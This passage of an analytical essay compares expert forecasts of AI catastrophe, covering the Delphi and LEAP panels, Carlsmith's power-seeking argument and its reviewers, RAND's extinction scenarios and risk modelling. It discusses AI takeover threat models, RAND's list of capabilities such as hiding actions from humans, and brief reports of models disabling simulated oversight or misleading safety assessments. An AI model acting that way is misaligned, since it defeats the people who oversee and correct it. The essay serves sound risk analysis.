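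The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its panellists and recalculating the mean each time. The intervals show how much the mean depends on which of these experts happened to answer. They don't measure how wrong the experts might be as a group, and they can't correct for a panel that was unusually worried from the start.

The ranking is also not very firm, because it is based on average severity on a five-point scale, and the five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk most relevant to loss of control, isn't on the list, but its estimated chance of catastrophic harm was about 17%, higher than that of false information.

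All the percentages are means, so a few very high answers could have raised them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about what probability to give the catastrophic level. The Delphi method often aims at consensus, but the team set a standard for consensus on other questions and not on severity, so the study doesn't show that the experts agreed on a figure near 21.5%.

The answer format may have raised the lower figures. People who divide points among five options tend to give each one something, and an even split would put 20% on catastrophe. Even with pragmatic efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. One participant called a catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely but still allowed for "a small tail risk". The 24 risks also include harm to AI systems themselves, which the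 scale had no category for and participants struggled to rate. Since such different risks all had estimates of at least 5%, that minimum seems to be at least partly a product of the format.

The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, participants gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues infer that developers can't be left to regulate themselves, because a company that slows down is worse off while everyone else benefits, and this argument is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 2%.

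The MIT AI Risk Initiative's results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asserts that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The paper supports this partly with American dam safety guidelines, but engineers can inspect a dam and study the failures of similar dams. The paper also cautions that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. A threshold that uncertain shouldn't trigger a legal duty by itself, though a government could reasonably treat the results as a reason to investigate.

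### Adding up 24 risks

The study's most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A natural next step is to ask how likely it is that at least one of them will. Suppose that 18 risks have a 10% chance each, the other six have 5%, and all are independent. Then the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-0.9^{18}\times 0.95^{6}\approx 89\%$$

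At the other extreme, the smaller risks might cause a catastrophe only when the largest one did. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%, the same as for the largest risk. The table is therefore consistent with a catastrophe by 2030 being either almost certain or fairly unlikely.

Saeri and colleagues reject the first reading. In a footnote, they warn against inferring a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. They don't endorse complete overlap either, and they give no combined figure.

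Some of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". It might also count under "competitive dynamics" if a company had rushed the model out to beat a rival, and under "governance failure" if no regulator had checked it. Other risks have little to do with each other, such as a data centre's carbon emissions and AI-assisted fraud. The combined chance must therefore be somewhere between the extremes, but the published percentages don't show where.

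The total also wouldn't represent any one person's beliefs, because specialists in environmental harm supplied one percentage and specialists in cyberattacks another. If each group overestimates the danger in its own field, adding the percentages would compound the error. Asking every participant to also estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have avoided the problem.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

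The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It regularly asks the same people new questions about AI, and plans to do so for three years. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute looked for experts whom policymakers would probably consult. The experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had helped build leading models, and staff at policy institutes.

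The first three waves included 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

LEAP also attracted a disproportionate number of people who were likely to be worried. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups to compensate, and reports that this barely changes the overall results. This weighting is an advantage over the Delphi study, which suggests something similar for future work. But it can correct only for characteristics that the institute records, so it won't help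 if worried economists are more likely to join than relaxed ones.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The institute pays participants and rewards accuracy on questions whose answers become known. These incentives should encourage careful thought about next year's investment in AI, but they can do much less for forecasts about 2100.

A panel is useful mainly because it can show people changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues think that repeating questions may help to separate real changes of view from noise, and to identify which experts respond best to new evidence. The institute first repeated one of its original questions in the eighth wave, when it asked again how much AI would affect society by 2040. It described that wave in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about catastrophe.

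### Slow and rapid progress

For the ninth wave, the institute kept the 2022 tournament's definition of a global catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and also if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

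| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, median expert | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress, median expert | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the main reason was that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

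LEAP's forecasts for 2100 are close to those from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was 2.13%, close to LEAP's slow scenario, and the AI specialists' was 12%, close to its rapid one. This may be a coincidence, but a change in the expected pace of AI can shift one group's forecasts by about as much as the two groups differed in 2022.

Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Some panellists thought AI would become so involved in everything that hardly any catastrophe could happen without it. This makes "directly caused by AI" hard to apply, because experts might disagree about whether to count an AI-assisted war.

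To combine the two scenarios into one overall forecast, we would need to know how likely the experts think each one is. The figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's first report, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, can't serve as these weights, because the question asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of events. An expert who felt certain of rapid progress but expected half of her colleagues to deny it would have answered 50%. An early version of the report presented the figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

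If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the median forecasts imply an overall chance of between 0.08% and 1% by 2030. Progress since the survey makes the slow scenario, and therefore the bottom of that range, look less likely. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. It is hard to describe AI that can do this as merely a capable assistant. However, the rapid scenario also requires robots as good as the best human workers, and the proof is not evidence about robots.

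### The two panels side by side

Participants in the ninth wave also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

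| | Delphi study | LEAP, global catastrophe | LEAP, smaller harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 2050, with a separate question on timing |
| Condition | No new safeguards aimed at AI | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | None |
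| What each forecast covers | One of 24 risks | Any catastrophe directly caused by AI | Any AI-driven event |
| Aggregation | Mean of specialists in that risk | Median expert | Median expert |
| Result | 21.5% for the highest risk | 0.08% or 1% by 2030 | 62% by 2050 |

LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe requires more than 800 times the number of deaths specified in the Delphi study, and a financial disaster that killed nobody could never qualify. A headline comparing 21.5% with 1% would therefore misleadingly suggest that one panel was about 20 times as worried as the other, or about 270 times with the slow scenario.

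LEAP's question about smaller events allows a fairer comparison, because it shares the $100 billion threshold. It needs a nearer date, though, and here the experts' answers on timing help. Supposing that such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. If these answers refer to events before the end of 2050, the chance of one by 2031 is

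$$0.62\times 0.25\approx 16\%$$

The same calculation gives 17.5% for superforecasters. If the experts instead assumed that the event happens at some point, possibly after 2050, the chance by 2031 could be as high as 25%. Multiplying two medians is also only approximate, because the same panellist may not have given both median answers. Still, the result is far closer to the Delphi figures than to 1%.

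The forecast of about 16% by 2031 is also far above the same panel's forecast of a global catastrophe, which is between 0.08% and 1% by 2030. The first is for an event that might kill 50 people and the second is for the deaths of 800 million, so an expert can hold both views consistently.

### How much disagreement is left

The two panels still seem to disagree somewhat. Leaving aside intangible harm, a Delphi catastrophe should be less likely than a LEAP harm event, because the financial thresholds are the same and Delphi's threshold of a million deaths is far higher than LEAP's 50. Yet the Delphi panel's mean for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, higher than LEAP's 16% for AI-driven events of every kind. Depending on how much the 24 risks overlap, the Delphi total is about 1.4 to 6 times LEAP's figure.

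The difference between means and medians might account for much of this gap. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean answers on extinction were about two to three times the medians. If the Delphi answers were similarly lopsided, the median for dangerous capabilities would be about 7% to 11%, below LEAP's 16%. The Delphi team has published its data, so anyone can check this.

Intangible harm probably explains some of the remaining difference between the panels' numbers. LEAP's experts also worry about it, but they forecast it separately, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's published index of democracy. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A participant in the Delphi study with the same fear could have included it in a forecast of catastrophe from power centralisation.

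The two panels also answered under different conditions. The main Delphi forecasts assumed no new safeguards, while LEAP's experts could assume that governments would respond. When Saeri and colleagues allowed for pragmatic efforts to reduce risk, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The Delphi participants specialized in particular harms, while LEAP's experts included many people who study AI's effects on the economy or build the technology.

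After all these adjustments, it isn't clear that LEAP's experts and the Delphi panel disagree much about disasters of this size. Saeri and colleagues make a similar but weaker claim, that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is modest support, because that range allows a tenfold difference.

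LEAP's forecasts are more informative about existential risk. The Delphi scale puts an existential threat to humanity in the same category as a $100 billion loss, so readers can't tell from the 21.5% whether the experts feared human extinction or a very expensive cyberattack. LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is still well short of extinction, though, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment.

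### What reached the public

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its report on the Delphi study with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The full definition came further down, so a reader who stopped at the first paragraph would not have known that a financial loss could count, or that the forecast was about harm from dangerous capabilities, not whether AI would gain them.

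The article contains two other mistakes. It describes the five listed risks as the ones with the highest probabilities of catastrophe, but the researchers had ranked them by average severity, and AI with conflicting goals had a higher probability than false information. It also states that the chances stayed above 10% after mitigation, which was true of only three of the five. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and false information fell to 10% or less.

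The error grew as other sites repeated the story. The summary in AInauten's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* changed "could kill millions" to "killing millions" and didn't mention money. PPC Land called the finding about 18 of 24 risks "precise", although the researchers had warned that small changes to their scale could change the count.

The way the researchers presented their work is partly to blame. The first takeaway on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, and the definition comes only later. The percentage is the average belief of a few dozen specialists, but "carry" makes it sound like a measured property of the risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* has an equally dramatic headline, but its second sentence gives all three parts of the definition,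 which cover deaths, dollar losses, and damage to democracy or privacy.

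## Reports that argue from premises or scenarios

An argued report sets out its reasoning, so critics can attack it one step at a time. The 2026 panels give the experts' answers but seldom the reasoning behind them. The best-known argued report on AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which also helped to fund the AI Impacts survey and paid for the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants. He divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

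### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument starts from instrumental convergence, in particular the idea that systems with almost any goal would find power useful. He contrasts the danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread and can't outwit the people containing it.

He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a fairly accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

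| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
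| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the technical argument is in the third premise. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the goals those systems end up with. Carlsmith expects this to make a completely safe system very hard to build. He still gives the premise a probability below 50%, because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and tests should reveal many problems before release.

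He compares the $1 trillion in the fourth premise to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Companies would probably have smaller accidents to learn from first, and governments might still regain control even after damage on that scale. He points out that nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he thinks the world would be in a dire position if people had let that much damage happen.

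Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise. Because of that premise, his 5% includes futures in which people survive without power. The 2022 tournament's question on extinction excluded those futures.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six probabilities unchanged, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think were more likely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to his premises, so readers can look up the evidence for a single step.

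### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and supply their own probabilities. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it requested only "a loose sense" of what they believed, explaining that even rough numbers were better than words such as "plausible". *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to 12 reviews by philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and others, and summarises their probabilities and main objections in a table. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Open Philanthropy added reviews by superforecasters in October 2023.

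The 12 overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. The median was between 2% and 3.5%, below Carlsmith's 5%, while the mean was about 17%. Neither average is a good guide to expert opinion, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. The table below shows individual answers, including those of two philosophers (David Thorstad and David Wallace), two forecasters (Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo), and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

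| | APS systems possible | Incentives | Safe systems much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
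| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimated 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070 but thought they would be quite dangerous if someone did. The engineer expected the systems to be possible but thought people would learn from early warnings before a very damaging failure.

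If APS systems turn out to be possible, Wallace's other answers imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's imply about 2.5%. By the end of 2026, a mathematician had used AI to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. Those AI systems may not meet every part of the APS definition, but a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 now looks far too low. Wallace's 2% relied on that 10% estimate, so anyone who cited it as reassuring has reason to re-examine it.

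Thorstad's tiny total depends on the 0.1% and 0.5% probabilities assigned to two premises. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% raises the total from about one in 4.5 million to 0.7%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about very small calculated risks applies here. Even a 1% chance that Carlsmith was right about those two premises and Thorstad was wrong would add a risk more than 300 times as large as Thorstad's total.

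Some of the disagreement may also come from misunderstanding. An anonymous computer scientist gave the last premise a probability of far less than 0.1%, which the summary table lists as a possible misreading of the question.

### How the product moves

The six-step estimate is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

where each $p$ is the probability of a premise given all the earlier ones. Changing any factor by some percentage changes the product by the same percentage. Ten extra points therefore matter most where the starting figure is low. Raising a 40% answer to 50% increases the total by a quarter, from 5.1% to 6.4%, but raising the 80% answer to 90% takes it only to 5.8%.

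| Change to Carlsmith's probabilities | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| All ten points lower | 1.6% |
| All ten points higher, with the last one capped at 100% | 12.7% |
| First premise certain | 7.9% |
| First two premises certain | 9.9% |
| Third premise raised to 75%, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's figure | 9.6% |

Hardly anyone could explain why the answer to one of these questions should be 65% rather than 55% or 75%, yet moving all six answers by that much changes the result almost eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

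Treating the first two premises as certain gives 9.9%, almost as high as his revised estimate. But if powerful systems arrive early, the probabilities of the later premises should change too. He gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety.

### Too many steps

Splitting a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, because people are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. If someone never gives any premise more than 90%, multiplying the probabilities for six premises gives the conclusion at most 53%. Splitting the same argument into twelve premises lowers that maximum to 28%.

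People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, any one safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and someone who multiplies 50% by itself three times will put the chance that all three fail at 12.5%. The correct answer is nearly three times as high:

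$$0.5\times0.9^3+0.5\times0.1^3 = 36.5\%$$

One failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so after the first safeguard fails, the chance that the second will fail is 82%, not 50%. Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities to avoid treating the failures as independent, but this works only if people adjust their later answers in this way.

He tested his own figures by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, since he already knew his earlier answer and concedes that he had got used to thinking in six steps. He also restated every premise optimistically, such as a 35% chance that APS systems *won't* be possible. That might reveal a framing effect, but it leaves the chain of events leading to disaster unchanged.

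Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wanted to change the steps in Carlsmith's argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. He uses only three factors, 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive, so we should break survival into steps rather than catastrophe. The concerned participants in the 2023 study made the same argument.

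Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Both sides have a point, and arithmetic can't settle which structure is better. A reader could at least estimate the risk with both structures and distrust the totals if they differ a lot.

### Routes the premises leave out

A catastrophe could also happen when one of the six premises is false. The full probability is

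$$P(C)=P(\text{all six})+P(\text{not all six})\,P(C\mid\text{not all six})$$

where $C$ is an existential catastrophe from AI. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. He leaves out disasters in which people use AI to take power for themselves, as well as those in which a system does terrible damage without seeking power. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he included every existential catastrophe involving AI.

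Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, but the probabilities he gave for the six premises multiply to only 44%. Omitted routes to catastrophe would explain the whole gap only if he saw a 38% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise failed. It is more likely that he also distrusted the multiplication, since his objections include the worry about arguments with many stages.

Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds because the premises omit some routes to catastrophe. The logic is valid, but it assumes that the six probabilities are right. If he has overestimated some of them, the true risk could be well below 5%.

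### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the scepticism behind his very low answers. He knows the argument well because he co-edited the 2025 book in which Carlsmith published a later version of it. Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but argues that this doesn't show the system would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Similarly, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

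Defenders of the argument usually reply that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that such examples involve simple systems and small mistakes. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, but it wouldn't be dangerous.

He adds that modern language models have a good grasp of human morality. He told GPT-4o, by then outdated, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

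This is good evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that a system would act on it. The International AI Safety Report described experiments in which other models disabled simulated oversight. Those experiments are far from showing a drive to take over the world, so Thorstad's question about the degree of misalignment is still fair.

He also criticises a mathematical argument that AI agents will tend to seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most possible sets of values in a simple model, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leads to nine others. If we shuffle the agent's values among the ten outcomes at random, it will prefer shutdown only one time in ten.

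Thorstad replies that training doesn't assign values at random. He says he would help an old lady across the street, not rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible sets of values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

One of his examples replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most agents would go there, which would give developers an easy way to make AI safe. If we think a clever agent would treat these states as much the same outcome, then we can't learn much about resistance to shutdown by counting outcomes either.

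This is a serious problem for the argument from counting, but less so for Carlsmith, who tried not to rely on models of agents that maximise a fixed set of values. He still thinks it reasonable to expect a system with flawed goals to seek power in *some* situations. But he concedes that showing it would do so in the situations it actually meets requires a broader assessment of how well people can control its goals, abilities and surroundings. His report includes such an assessment, and he has said that he should have explained the connection more clearly.

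Thorstad mainly shows that the leading arguments don't prove the claim they need. Carlsmith never treated that claim as proved, since he gave the third premise a 40% probability. A reader who finds Thorstad persuasive should lower that figure, but lowering it to 0.1% would take strong positive evidence that developers can reliably give AI good goals, and GPT-4o's answers about cancer provide only a little.

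### RAND's extinction report

The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reasons from scenarios and gives no probability. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried.

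The researchers looked at nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction by either of the other routes, though it would be immensely difficult to bring about and couldn't happen by accident.

They also identified four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without intending to. The list is useful because safety researchers can look for each requirement separately. The requirements are also likely to be correlated, since a system good at persuading people could probably get control of equipment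 more easily.

RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction was an analysis by three people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) described it as three simulations, which makes it sound like a test of a real AI system. The researchers could examine only the methods they thought of. Finding a workable method would show that extinction was possible, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, especially if the attacker is smarter than the researchers.

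The larger limitation of the RAND report is that the team considered only complete extinction. Conquerors seldom have to kill a whole population to rule it, and an AI system that had already taken control would be in no hurry to do anything else. Someone could accept everything in the report and still agree with Carlsmith's 5% estimate if they expected most of the catastrophes it covers to leave people alive but powerless.

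Vermeer's team doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were useful for policy, but its phrase "very hard" is as open to interpretation as the UN panel's "may". Vermeer also advises against halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about values, which a study of whether extinction is feasible can't establish.

### Formal risk models

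Engineers have long combined scenarios with probabilities. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how to do something similar for AI. The question has practical importance because the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

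They compare two designs. One models a particular chain of events, such as a cyberattack. The expected harm in a year is

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{chance that every step succeeds} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. About three attacks will succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, nearly eight will. A modest improvement at each step therefore more than doubles the number of successful attacks. Small changes to the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises compound in the same way, because both calculations multiply the probabilities together.

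The other design is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence others. It can represent connections that a simple chain leaves out, and modellers can update it as evidence arrives, but it requires far more numbers. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, and each needs its own probability. Members of the group developed both designs, so their comparison is informed but not independent.

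Most current models avoid the difficulty by assuming that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and modellers seldom have the data to estimate those relationships.

The models also cover only the scenarios their builders chose to include, so many of them work best as lower bounds on risk. A lower bound may be enough to compare two safety measures, but not to certify that a system is safe. Coverage is weakest for loss of control, which has no past cases to learn from and no standard catalogue of steps like the one cybersecurity specialists use.

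When data are missing, modellers have to ask people for estimates. Workshop participants thought specialists in the relevant field gave the most valid answers, but few specialists understand AI well enough to judge how it changes their field. Skilled forecasters are a possible substitute and might match specialists on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge, for example, how much a particular AI ability would help with one technical step of an attack.

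The newest option is to use simulated experts, language models that researchers instruct to answer as specialists would. They are cheap and available in any field, and some studies have found that their risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If human experts give three events chances of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a model gives them 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's estimates is ten times as high. Researchers could also ask one model the same question a thousand times and get a very stable average, but all the answers would still come from a single source.

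Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible answers about cybersecurity, but nobody has yet shown that the numbers they give are right. In other experiments, models gave conflicting answers and favoured situations common in their training data.

Using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is also circular. A model that recognises a safety assessment might give misleading answers, and policymakers might distrust its figures even if they were accurate. Jackson and colleagues recommend more testing and human oversight of the simulated experts. That would make better use of the specialists' time but would still depend on the few people who understand both AI and the field in question.

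## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

In 2025, an expert report that gave no probability of disaster helped shape a California law on catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law just over three months after the report came out. Legislative staff publish a detailed analysis of each bill, so readers can see which provisions came from the experts, which predated the report, and which came from bargaining with industry.

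### A veto and a request

California state senator Scott Wiener had tried to pass a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to write safety protocols and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

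Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

That month he asked three people to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025. All 23 authors had posts at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, a much narrower group than the international panels.

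The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the group's task as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models. The finished report synthesizes existing literature, includes historical case studies, and contains no forecast of its own. Its account of the state of AI and its risks relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report. At least four of the California authors had helped write that report, so the two are not independent.

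### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of testing AI is too immature for policymakers to rely only on harms that have already happened. They would also count simulations, theory and history as evidence. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. But physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

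The report's first long case study is about internet security. Engineers designed the early network for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the connected machines but lost control of it, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, its basic design was very hard to change.

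The other two cases involve companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know, and have outsiders check it.

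The California Report on Frontier AI Policy draws its three cases from moments when regulation could have made a difference. That is a sensible way to study how to regulate, but it can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the danger was real in all three cases. A study of how far to trust warnings would also need cases in which experts raised an alarm and the predicted harm didn't occur.

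Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports and cooperate far more than tobacco companies did. The authors reply that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Their comparison best supports the modest claim that a manufacturer often knows more about its product's dangers than the government does.

### What the authors say about catastrophe

The report sorts risks by the strength of the evidence, following the International AI Safety Report. Scams, bias and privacy violations have already done clear harm. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence is "unclear but growing". Some experts think these dangers are decades away, while others think harm to society as a whole could come within months. The authors warn of "potentially irreversible harms", but they set no threshold for a catastrophe and don't discuss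 extinction.

They also define loss of control loosely, as models operating in harmful ways without direct control by a human overseer. The intrusions of summer 2026 would probably meet that definition, but they did not meet the stricter one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

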